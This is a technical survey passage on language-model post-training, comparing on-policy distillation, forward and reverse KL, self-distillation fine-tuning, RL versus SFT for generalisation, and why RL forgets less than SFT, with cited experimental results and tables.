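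Gu and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 12,500 human-written instructions and answers. They scored responses with Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. With a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA teacher and a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA student, MiniLLM averaged 29.7 over five test sets. SFT on the teacher's responses averaged 27.5, and so did matching the teacher's token probabilities on the human-written answers. The teacher scored 29.4.

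Reverse KL may not account for the whole gain, because MiniLLM also trained the student on text that it had largely written itself. Rouge-L measures closeness to one reference answer, so it wouldn't reveal a loss of variety.

### Separating the direction from the source of the text

A more general loss makes the two choices explicit:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\rho}\left[\sum_t D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid y_{<t}),\, p(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

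Here $\rho$ is whichever model writes the text, and $D$ is the divergence between the next-token distributions. Generalised knowledge distillation (GKD), introduced in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), lets the trainer choose the divergence and the fraction of training text that comes from the student. In one test, the teacher was a copy of the student that had been through SFT on school mathematics. The teacher solved 20.5% of the test problems, and the student solved 14.4% before training. Students trained on their own text overtook the teacher and did better than students distilled on fixed text.

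People often confuse the two choices because one pairing is mathematically natural. The KL between whole responses splits into a sum over tokens:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The same formula holds with $\pi$ and $p$ exchanged. Reverse KL over whole responses is therefore averaged over student-written text, and forward KL over teacher-written text. But a trainer can still use forward KL at each token of a student-written response. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) describes this combination in words, but its formula averages over the teacher's text.

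Even the natural pairing is only approximate in practice, because most programs use the partial, token-by-token gradient described earlier.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, tested forward and reverse KL on both student-written and teacher-written text. They distilled eight-billion-parameter Llama teachers into one-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions, using two learning rates and three random seeds, and computed both directions over the full vocabulary. Forward KL averaged 71% to 73% accuracy in every setting. Reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%, depending heavily on the learning rate, and worked better on student-written text. The best result was 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text, so the source of the text made almost no difference once the direction and learning rate were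 well chosen. Forward KL also gave larger gains in pass@k.

The gradients suggest why reverse KL is so sensitive. For forward KL, the gradient on a token's logit is the difference between the student's and teacher's probabilities for that token, so its size never exceeds one. The reverse KL gradient involves the logarithm of their ratio. If the student gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the teacher gives one of them one in a million, the forward gradient is 0.5 and the reverse gradient is 3.5. When the student gives a token a tiny probability, the reverse gradient is close to zero. A step size that suits one of these cases will be far too large or too small for the other.

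In these experiments, student-written text consistently improved results on harder versions of the arithmetic task under both KL directions, although the advantage didn't reliably persist after later RL.

### What each direction does to entropy

In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) also varied the two choices separately and measured entropy. They found that the low entropy of students after on-policy distillation comes from using reverse KL at each token, and that sampling from the student has much less effect.

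For forward KL, they prove an exact result. A language model's last layer multiplies its internal state by a weight matrix to get the logits, so scaling that matrix scales every logit. At an optimum, a slight scaling can't change the loss, which means that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_v \big(\pi(v) - p(v)\big)\,z_v\right] = 0$$

where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and the average is over the training contexts. Since $\log\pi(v)$ is $z_v$ minus a constant, and both sets of probabilities sum to one, $\log\pi(v)$ can replace $z_v$. Rearranging gives

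$$H(\pi) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)$$

with every term averaged over those contexts. A student that ends 0.1 away from its teacher in forward KL will therefore have an entropy 0.1 higher per token. The extra entropy measures the student's failure to match the teacher, so it doesn't necessarily mean more useful variety.

Reverse KL usually lowers entropy. In a small simulation, it raised entropy when the student had far too little capacity or the teacher was very uncertain, but Zucchet and Linderman didn't see entropy increase on average in language models.

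The choice between forward and reverse KL hardly matters when the student is already close to the teacher. If the teacher gives one of two tokens a probability of 0.50 and the student gives it 0.49, the gradient on that token's logit has a magnitude of about 0.01 with either divergence.

### Costs and scores

Interest in on-policy distillation grew largely because it takes little compute. The Qwen3 Technical Report compares it with RL by 2024 AIME scores, starting from a student already trained on teacher-written text.

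| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher-written text only | 55.0% | not reported |
| Then RL | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines Lab reproduced the pattern with Qwen3-8B-Base. The student reached 60% after SFT on 400,000 prompts, and 70% after about 150 further steps of on-policy distillation. By extrapolation, SFT alone would have needed about two million prompts to reach 70%. That would require 9 times as much computation as on-policy distillation if the teacher's responses already existed, and about 30 times as much if the teacher had to generate them.

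These comparisons leave out the computation used to train the teacher. RL can discover a strategy that no available model has, while distillation can only copy one from a teacher that already has it. In a further experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained a model with RL, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached the teacher's level in 7 to 10 times fewer steps than RL had taken, and with 50 to 100 times less computation. Most of the computation in RL therefore seems to go into finding good behaviour, and much less into learning it once a teacher can provide feedback on each token.

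### Using forward KL where the teacher is uncertain

*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) examines what is lost by training with reverse KL. It measures the share of tokens in answers to AIME problems where several tokens were plausible, defined as an entropy of at least 1.0. The share was 18.5% for the teacher, Qwen3-8B, but only 6.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter student after on-policy distillation. A solution could often go several ways at these positions.

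Jin and colleagues also trained a simple student to match a distribution over 80 outcomes, five of which were especially likely. The student's most likely outcome changed 84 times during training when the teacher was uncertain and 7 times when it was confident. They conclude that reverse KL gives an unstable signal when the teacher is uncertain. But the uncertain teacher's top outcomes were each only about 1.2 times as likely as the next, so even small errors in a good fit would often change their order.

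Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation (EOPD) keeps the usual reverse-KL update at every token. Where the teacher's entropy is above 0.8, EOPD also adds a forward-KL term, summed over the teacher's 16 most likely tokens. After the early stages of training, the added term applies to about 15% to 20% of tokens and makes each step about 4.5% slower.

The table gives averages over their six mathematics benchmarks for a four-billion-parameter student, with eight attempts per problem.

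| Method | Text written by | KL to the teacher | Accuracy per attempt | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | Teacher | Forward | 36.6% | 58.0% |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Reverse | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| EOPD | Student | Reverse, plus forward where uncertain | 43.3% | 61.8% |
| GRPO | Student | None | 41.8% | 56.5% |

Ordinary distillation was much less accurate than the on-policy version, but had a slightly higher pass@8. EOPD had the highest accuracy and pass@8. Its gains in pass@8 were smaller for the two smaller students, at 1.4 and 2.4 percentage points. Some of these benchmarks have only 30 problems, so one problem can change a score by more than three points.

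More randomness alone doesn't explain EOPD's gain. An entropy bonus kept the 1.7-billion-parameter student's entropy about as high as EOPD did, but the student ended up further from the teacher at uncertain positions and was less accurate on all four benchmarks tested. Adding forward KL at a random 20% of positions also did worse than EOPD on most measures. Part of EOPD's advantage may come from lower noise, since its forward term uses 16 tokens at a time and its reverse term uses one.

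Completely replacing reverse KL with forward KL had little effect. When trained on its own text, the student scored 67.2% per attempt on MATH500 with forward KL and 67.8% with reverse KL, and neither was consistently better at pass@8. With forward KL, the source of the text mattered more than Piskorz and colleagues found. MATH500 accuracy rose from 64.5% when half the text was student-written to 67.2% when all of it was.

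### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Distillation normally needs a better model than the student. *Self-distillation fine-tuning* (SDFT) creates one by giving the student's own model extra information. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, designed it to learn from expert demonstrations with less forgetting than SFT. Each training step works as follows:

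1. The student generates a response from the prompt alone.
2. The teacher receives the prompt, an expert's answer to it, and an instruction to answer in its own way. It then gives next-token probabilities along the student's response.
3. The trainer moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities at each token.
4. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's, so that they follow a moving average.

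The last step is a compromise between a teacher with fixed weights, which didn't benefit from what the student had learned, and a teacher with the student's current weights, which made training unstable.

The method depends on the demonstration improving the model without changing it much. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right tool call 42% of the time without a demonstration and every time with one. The model with a demonstration had a KL divergence of 0.68 from the original model, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with SFT on the demonstrations.

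SDFT is also a form of KL-regularised RL. If the reward is the log-probability of a response given the demonstration minus its log-probability without it, then the tilted target at $\beta = 1$ is the teacher's distribution. This derivation leads to reverse KL, but Shenfeld and colleagues report that forward KL worked best. The likely reason, according to Zucchet and Linderman, is that self-distillation lowers entropy, because a model that has seen the answer is more certain than one that has not, and the best divergences compensate for this.

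SDFT needs about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and takes four times as long. It also needs a model that can make good use of a demonstration. On science questions, SDFT did worse than SFT with a three-billion-parameter model, but four points better with seven billion parameters and seven points better with 14 billion. Students sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text" from a teacher that had a text in its prompt, even though their own prompts contained no text of this kind.

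When there are no expert demonstrations, a model's own attempts can take their place. In *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) sample eight responses to each problem and usually show the teacher two successful ones and a failed one. They use reverse KL for mathematics and Jensen-Shannon divergence for other tasks, to keep training stable.

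### Why new facts are hard for reverse KL

In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) changed SDFT so that neither model generates text during training. Their method, Gold-Conditioned Distillation (GCD), compares the student's and teacher's next-token probabilities along the correct response from the dataset, which is also in the teacher's prompt. Because the text is fixed, they could reverse the KL without changing anything else.

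They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on two tasks. One used 400 questions about news from after the model's original training, with the test questions worded differently from the training questions. The other was tool use, which the model could already partly do.

| Method | Text | KL | New facts | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 1.5% | 34.0% |
| SFT | Dataset | Forward | 36.8% | 60.8% |
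| GCD | Dataset | Forward | 38.0% | 66.3% |
| GCD, reversed | Dataset | Reverse | 11.0% | 55.7% |
| SDFT | Student | Forward | 10.3% | 55.7% |

Reverse KL learned most of the tool-use task but few of the new facts. The 27-percentage-point gap on new facts is about 108 test questions, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Zhu and colleagues ran this comparison on only one model and kept the learning rate they had used for forward KL. Given how sensitive reverse KL was in Piskorz and colleagues' experiments, a different rate might have narrowed the gap.

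Teaching the student something it doesn't know is the hard case because the reverse-KL gradient almost vanishes, as it does for a nearly lost mode. Suppose a correct answer begins with a name to which the student gives a probability of one in a million. The teacher, which has the answer in its prompt, gives the name 90%. The gradient on the name's logit is 0.9 under forward KL and 0.000016 under reverse KL. If training changes only that logit, using plain gradient descent with small steps, raising the name's probability to 50% takes about 4,000 times as long under reverse KL. For tool use, the student already gives many of the right tokens a reasonable probability, so the difference between the two directions is much smaller.

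Sampling doesn't cause this, because the correct name is in the training text every time. A narrow target doesn't cause it either, since the teacher is the same in both cases. *$D^2$-OPD* (2026), a distillation method whose targets can include tokens that are rare under the student, uses forward KL for the same reason. It sums over the teacher's most likely tokens, because the student would rarely sample the ones it most needs to learn.

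SDFT's result shows that forward KL isn't enough when the student writes the text. Suppose the student names the wrong place for an earthquake. Forward KL still makes the first token of the right name more likely at that position. But the rest of the response follows from the wrong name, so the student isn't trained to continue the right one. Zhu and colleagues add that the teacher's guidance on a mistaken response may be unreliable. They tried several learning rates for SDFT, and none helped much.

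Shenfeld and colleagues reported a very different result, with 89% of questions about new events answered correctly after SDFT and 80% after SFT. Their task was easier, judging by the SFT score. It had about 100 questions on each of a few articles about natural disasters, so the same facts came up repeatedly. Their teacher also saw both the whole article and the answer. Accuracy was 75% when the teacher saw only the article, and lower still when it saw only the answer. Their model was also larger, but size can't fully explain the difference, because Zhu and colleagues got only 5.8% with SDFT on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

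Thinking Machines Lab avoided the difficulty by using SFT for facts and on-policy distillation for behaviour. SFT on the company's internal documents raised Qwen3-8B's score on questions about them from 18% to 43%. According to the report, SFT can teach the student to produce new tokens, while training with reverse KL shifts probability among tokens the student already produces.

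## Which learns a new task better, RL or SFT?

Thinking Machines Lab chose SFT to teach facts and on-policy training to teach behaviour, which suggests that the better method depends on what the model has to learn. An influential early comparison concluded more simply that models trained with RL learn rules that carry over to new versions of a task, while models trained with SFT memorise their examples. Later experiments traced much of that gap to the SFT data. Meanwhile, other researchers began to doubt that RL teaches models anything new.

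### Why RL might learn better

An SFT example usually shows a model how to continue a solution that is correct so far. But if a model makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, 63% of its 100-step solutions will contain at least one mistake, and flawless examples never show it how to recover. In RL the model writes the responses itself, so it trains on the situations its own mistakes create.

RL also doesn't require the model to copy anyone's style, since a verifier that checks only the answer gives the same reward to a correct solution in any style. The SFT loss counts every token, whether or not it affects the answer. Suppose that 20 tokens of a 500-token solution determine whether it is right, with an average loss of 2 each, and the other 480 reflect only the writer's habits, with an average loss of 0.3 each. Then 78% of the total loss comes from style.

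Finally, RL directly lowers the probability of wrong responses, an effect researchers call a *negative gradient*. In the three-response example, the policy starts with probability 0.6 on the wrong answer A, and 0.3 and 0.1 on the correct answers B and C. An update against A lowers its logit by 0.4 times the step size, and raises the logits of B and C by 0.3 and 0.1 times the step size. The policy quickly becomes more accurate, but B, which was already more likely than C, gains more.

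*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested when on-policy sampling and negative gradients matter. In one task, the best responses were very short, and the starting model rarely wrote such short responses. RL learned faster when its samples came from a more recent copy of the policy. DPO, which has a negative gradient, beat SFT trained on the preferred responses, although neither method used new samples. In another task, the best responses were of ordinary length, and all the methods did about equally well.

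They explain this by the direction of the KL divergence. A mode-seeking method can quickly move probability to some of the good responses, while maximum likelihood tries to raise the probability of all of them. This speed is also a risk, because in some runs DPO made even the preferred responses less likely and moved probability to responses outside the training data, which may be better or worse.

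### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

The best-known comparison is by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks, then tested it with changed rules or images. In GeneralPoints, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In V-IRL, the model followed directions through city streets. It gave its moves as compass directions in training, and as turns such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test.

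RL and SFT started from the same model, which had already been trained with some SFT, and used the same amount of compute. The table shows performance on the changed tasks.

| Task | Change | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | Card values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, as images | Card values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, as text | Names of moves | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
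| Navigation, as images | Names of moves | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards, as images | Colour of cards | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation, as images | Different cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

For the renamed moves, the figures are the share of individual steps that were correct, which is easier than completing a route.

RL improved every score, while SFT lowered them all. But when the card values changed, RL gained only three or four percentage points, so most of the gap came from SFT making the model worse. RL's gain also depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from a checker. On the text version of the card game, RL raised the score under the new rule by 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 points with one.

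RL still needed SFT. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the original Llama model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the checker couldn't extract an answer. RL also failed to restore performance under the new rules when it started from a model overtrained with SFT.

### How much of the gap comes from the SFT data

A fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is suspiciously large for a model that has only learned to navigate badly. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) found a similar collapse in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. When they trained models to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right" and then told them to use numbers or letters instead, the success rate fell to zero.

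To find out why, they kept the new instructions but gave credit for the old words. The SFT model based on Qwen2.5-7B now succeeded 93% of the time. It could still solve the puzzles, but it ignored the new instructions after training on examples that all had the same instructions.

To fix this, Lin and colleagues changed the names of the moves from example to example. They also tried training on written-out reasoning instead of answers alone. The table gives the Qwen model's success rates. "Renamed moves" is the average over three sets of new names, and the harder puzzles have a larger grid and two boxes.

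| Training | Original puzzles | Renamed moves | Harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT on answers, varied names | 91% | 88% | 9% |
| SFT on reasoning | 100% | 58% | 28% |
| SFT on reasoning, varied names | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| RL after a little SFT | 90% | 67% | 10% |

Varying the names fixed the problem with instructions, but the harder puzzles also required reasoning. SFT with both varied names and reasoning beat RL in every column. However, the RL baseline was weak, solving only 43% of even the original puzzles with a Llama model. On a version of the card game with five cards instead of four, RL on the Llama model scored 37%, compared with 23% for the best SFT.

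The results of SFT also depend on how long it runs. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, the model had improved greatly at mathematics but little at programming and science. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on a programming benchmark and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions. On several benchmarks, performance fell before it rose, so an evaluation after a short run would have missed the benefit.

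Repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. With the same batch size and number of updates, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on the science questions, while one pass through all 20,480 gave 46.8%. Solution quality also mattered, as SFT on lower-quality mathematics solutions cut the programming score to 20.4%. Ren and colleagues didn't train a model with RL for comparison, so their results show that SFT can generalise, but not that it does so as well as RL.

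Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared RL and SFT on mathematics problems while varying how much data SFT received. RL used eight responses per problem, so SFT on one correct response per problem was at a disadvantage. RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on twelve other reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT came close when it had as many correct responses as RL had seen, about 39,000. It matched RL when Hou and colleagues added about 98,000 incorrect responses, which may still contain useful steps. SFT did better than RL when 90% of the responses came from the RL-trained model and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B.

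Part of the gap between RL and SFT may be due to answer formatting. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the base model scored 9.2%, one of the SFT models 1.1% and the RL model 45.7%. Guessing would give about 10%, so a score of 1.1% probably means that the scoring program rarely found an answer in the expected form.

Hou and colleagues also think that larger datasets help because they contain more of the rarer ways to solve a problem. They prove, for a very simple model, that SFT fails on variations that need a method too rare in its data, while RL learns every correct method equally well. The RL result depends on starting from a policy that treats all the methods alike. As earlier sections showed, RL tends to make whichever correct answer starts out more common even more dominant.

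A bigger limitation is that these SFT successes relied on data from RL-trained models. Lin and colleagues took their written-out reasoning from a model that had already learned each task through RL, and Hou and colleagues took 90% of their best mixture from the RL-trained version of the same model. These experiments show that SFT can pass on what a model learned through RL, but not that SFT could have replaced RL in learning it.

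### What SFT can do that RL can't

SFT can teach responses that the model would almost never produce by itself, such as those containing the new facts in the distillation experiments. It also takes less compute per update, because it only processes existing examples, while RL has to generate several responses to every prompt and score them. The comparison changes if someone has to pay experts to write the examples or run a large model to generate them.

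SFT usually comes before RL because it can teach the basic form of an answer. Lin and colleagues' base models rarely earned any reward on the puzzles or the card game, so they gave each model ten SFT updates before starting RL. Chu and colleagues needed SFT for the same reason. But many developers skip SFT and apply RL directly to base models that already answer some problems correctly.

### Fine-tuning on the model's own correct responses

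Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, also called filtered fine-tuning, lies between RL and SFT. It needs no demonstrator, unlike ordinary SFT, and has no negative gradient, unlike RL. Some methods repeat it in rounds, sampling from the improved policy each time. STaR (2022) keeps reasoning that leads to the right answer, and RAFT (2023) keeps the responses that a reward model scores highest.

The direction of KL that they minimise depends on how many updates they make in each round. Let $\pi_t$ be the policy at the start of a round, $q$ its chance of a correct answer, and $r(y)$ a reward of 0 or 1. The responses that survive the filter come from the distribution

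$$p_t(y) = \frac{r(y)\,\pi_t(y)}{q}$$

SFT on them minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, \pi)$, the forward direction, by following

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_t}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\big] = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

At the first update of a round, $\pi$ is still $\pi_t$, so the right-hand side is the REINFORCE gradient divided by $q$. A method that draws new samples after every update therefore does RL without a KL penalty, whereas one that makes many updates on the same samples fits a fixed target with forward KL.

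In the three-response example, fitting the first round's target perfectly leaves B three times as likely as C, and later rounds change nothing. With one small update per round, the policy follows the same path as RL without a KL penalty, so B becomes even more likely relative to C. Tajwar and colleagues draw the same distinction, proving that filtered fine-tuning minimises forward KL on a fixed set of responses, and a regularised form of reverse KL when the samples are on-policy.

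*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) compared GRPO with filtered fine-tuning on an artificial task. A small model had to reduce a string of letters to a single target letter, using rewriting rules it had learned in pre-training. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more than the 256 tokens allowed, so the model had to combine several rules into one step. Filtered fine-tuning improved faster at first but levelled off, while GRPO kept improving and did much better on the hardest problems.

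Both methods led the model to try shortcuts, but after filtered fine-tuning far more of them were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain this by what GRPO does with failures. For a group with both successes and failures, GRPO's push on a particular kind of step is proportional to

$$\frac{k^+}{n^+} - \frac{k^-}{n^-}$$

where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of successes and failures, and $k^+$ and $k^-$ are how many of each contain the step. If an invalid shortcut appears in one of two successes and five of six failures, the result is −0.33, and GRPO makes it less likely. Filtered fine-tuning trains on the success that contains the shortcut and never sees the failures.

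This can't be the whole explanation, because filtered fine-tuning also discourages, on average, a step that is more common in failures. Raising the probability of the responses that pass the filter lowers the probability of everything else. How the methods weight problems may also matter. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Relative to a problem solved half the time, a problem solved 1% of the time therefore gets about five times as much weight under GRPO as under a method that pools all correct responses.

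### Does RL add abilities or only reliability?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether RL lets models solve problems that were previously out of reach. It gives models many attempts at each problem, because a single-attempt score can rise even when the original model could already solve the same problems occasionally. For example, if RL raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 2% to 80%, its single-attempt score improves greatly, but the original model already had a 99% chance of solving that problem at least once in 256 attempts.

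One study compared base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. It measured pass@$k$, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about nine points at pass@128. In one RL training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, beat its base model at every $k$.

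Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On school mathematics, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model did so for 23 of 25. Programming tests are much harder to pass by luck, and the results there were similar.

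Yue and colleagues conclude that the RL models' reasoning was already present in the base models. But a language model gives some probability to every possible text, so "already present" is a matter of degree. The dispute is about how large an increase in probability should count as a new ability.

The ProRL paper argues that longer RL training can solve problems that the base model fails even after extensive sampling. Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment supports this. With 1,024 attempts, their pre-trained model solved 17.5% of the test problems and none at the two hardest levels, while the RL model reliably solved problems at those levels with 16 attempts. They found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits. However, the 256-token limit was what made the hardest string problems difficult, so the pre-trained model might have solved some of them with a higher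 limit. RL did still teach the model combined steps that were absent from its pre-training data.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) measured the effect of such limits in 20 published RL models, including ProRL v2, all trained from models that already wrote long reasoning. It divided each change in pass@1 into three parts: finishing within the token limit more often, being correct more often when finished, and solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and always got wrong.

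With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing answers within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. On physics problems, it accounted for all of ProRL v2's gain at the token limit used in its training. In the 16 cases where the starting model nearly always finished, RL mostly made the model answer correctly more often. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test set. Of 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, about five held up when Yang sampled again or read the solutions. Yang tested only mathematics and physics, so longer RL may still add more on other kinds of task.

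*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same trade-off for Qwen3-14B, where RL raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

Even so, RL does more than reinforce answers that were already likely. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had Qwen3-4B-Base write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but replaced its token with the RL model's wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RL model's 19.3%. Starting every solution with "Alright", as the RL model did, was enough to raise it to 13.2%. With the same opening, using the base model's most likely token wherever the models disagreed raised it to only 14.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from choices that the base model would not usually have made.

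The combined system also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the RL model. The loss of variety during RL is therefore not an unavoidable price of higher accuracy. (The combined system runs both models for every token, so each attempt costs more.)

These experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Given the results, ordinary RL runs on such models probably don't add many abilities, but the experiments can't show what much larger runs add.

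### When each method should win

SFT should work better than RL when the model almost never succeeds at the task and good examples are available. The examples can come from people or a stronger model, but they should show the reasoning and vary whatever may change later, and the model should train on them for long enough. If the examples are good but the model still makes frequent mistakes, a short period of SFT followed by RL is better than either alone.

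RL should learn a new task better than SFT when the model succeeds occasionally, the reward is reliable and there are no better solutions to copy. Its advantage should be largest when the model can produce good responses but rarely does, because on-policy sampling and negative gradients matter most then. If good responses are already common, filtered fine-tuning may do nearly as well and is simpler to run. Filtered fine-tuning is also a sensible first step when RL is unstable, though in Abdulsalam and colleagues' task it stopped improving sooner than RL did.

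Whether RL or SFT does better can depend on how many attempts the model gets. RL is most useful when the model has to answer correctly on the first attempt or within a tight token limit. If a program can check hundreds of attempts, the base model may solve more problems than its RL-trained version, and a model trained with SFT on a stronger model's solutions may solve more than either.

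## Why does RL forget less than SFT?

Learning a new task can make a model worse at others. Most comparisons find less of this forgetting after RL than after SFT, although the textbook account of KL divergence predicts the opposite. Reverse KL penalises a dropped mode only slightly, so RL should readily give up old behaviour, while SFT, which is mass-covering, should preserve it. But this prediction assumes that both methods train towards a target that contains the old behaviour, and SFT's target doesn't contain it when the training examples cover only the new task.

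### Gains and losses after training on one task

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters on IFEval (following precise instructions), MMLU (multiple-choice general knowledge) or Countdown. They tested each model on the other two tasks, on competition mathematics and on two sets of safety tests. The SFT examples were correct responses written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. RL used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise.

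The table gives the gain on the new task and the average loss on the others, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
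| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT improved performance on IFEval more than GRPO did, but it caused larger losses on other tasks in every row. On AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary conversation, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 fell from 41.6% to 0.0% after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0% after RL.

A win rate of zero suggests that the model had stopped writing normal answers, rather than lost all its abilities. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) point out in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that the Countdown examples contained no written reasoning. The model may have learned to give only a final answer to every prompt.

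SFT on a model's own responses can also cause forgetting. Chen and colleagues tested this with Self-SFT, which trains each model on correct responses that it wrote beforehand. With MMLU as the new task, a one-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks after Self-SFT, compared with 28.9 after SFT on the larger model's responses and 0.3 after GRPO.

### A policy with one mode and a policy with two

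To explain the puzzle, Chen and colleagues returned to Gaussians. Their target has 75% of its probability in an old mode centred at −3 and 25% in a new mode centred at 3.5. They trained the policy until its overlap with the new mode had risen by 0.9, on a scale where 1 is a complete match, then measured how much overlap with the old mode it had lost.

When the policy was a single Gaussian that started near the old mode, forward KL forgot less than reverse KL, as the textbook account predicts, losing 0.64 of the old overlap compared with 0.70. They then gave the policy two Gaussians, one near the old mode and a spare one at 0.5. Forward KL now lost 0.12 of the old overlap, while reverse KL moved the spare Gaussian to the new mode and left the other almost unchanged. They think a language model is more like the second policy because it already has many modes.

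Reverse KL had an advantage here unrelated to its direction. The samples for forward KL came only from the new mode, but the target for reverse KL must have included the old mode too. Otherwise, a policy with 75% of its probability on the old mode would have a reverse KL above 30, and training would quickly remove that mode from the policy.

The result also depended on the settings. With forward KL, the model forgot badly at a learning rate of 0.15 and failed to learn the new mode at 0.01, the rate used for reverse KL. When the spare Gaussian started further from the new mode, the model began to forget with reverse KL too. This suggests that RL should preserve old abilities best when the model can already do something close to the new task.

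### Whether the target includes the old behaviour

In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan turn this simulation into theorems. In the simplest case, old and new behaviour don't overlap, and the policy can already produce both perfectly. All it has to learn is the share $\beta_{\text{old}}$ of its probability to give the old behaviour. If the SFT data contain only new behaviour, the forward KL is

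$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \pi) = \log\frac{1}{1-\beta_{\text{old}}}$$

This is smallest when $\beta_{\text{old}} = 0$, so the optimum abandons the old behaviour completely. For RL, they assume a target that gives the old behaviour a share $\alpha$. The reverse KL is then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \beta_{\text{old}}\log\frac{\beta_{\text{old}}}{\alpha} + (1-\beta_{\text{old}})\log\frac{1-\beta_{\text{old}}}{1-\alpha}$$

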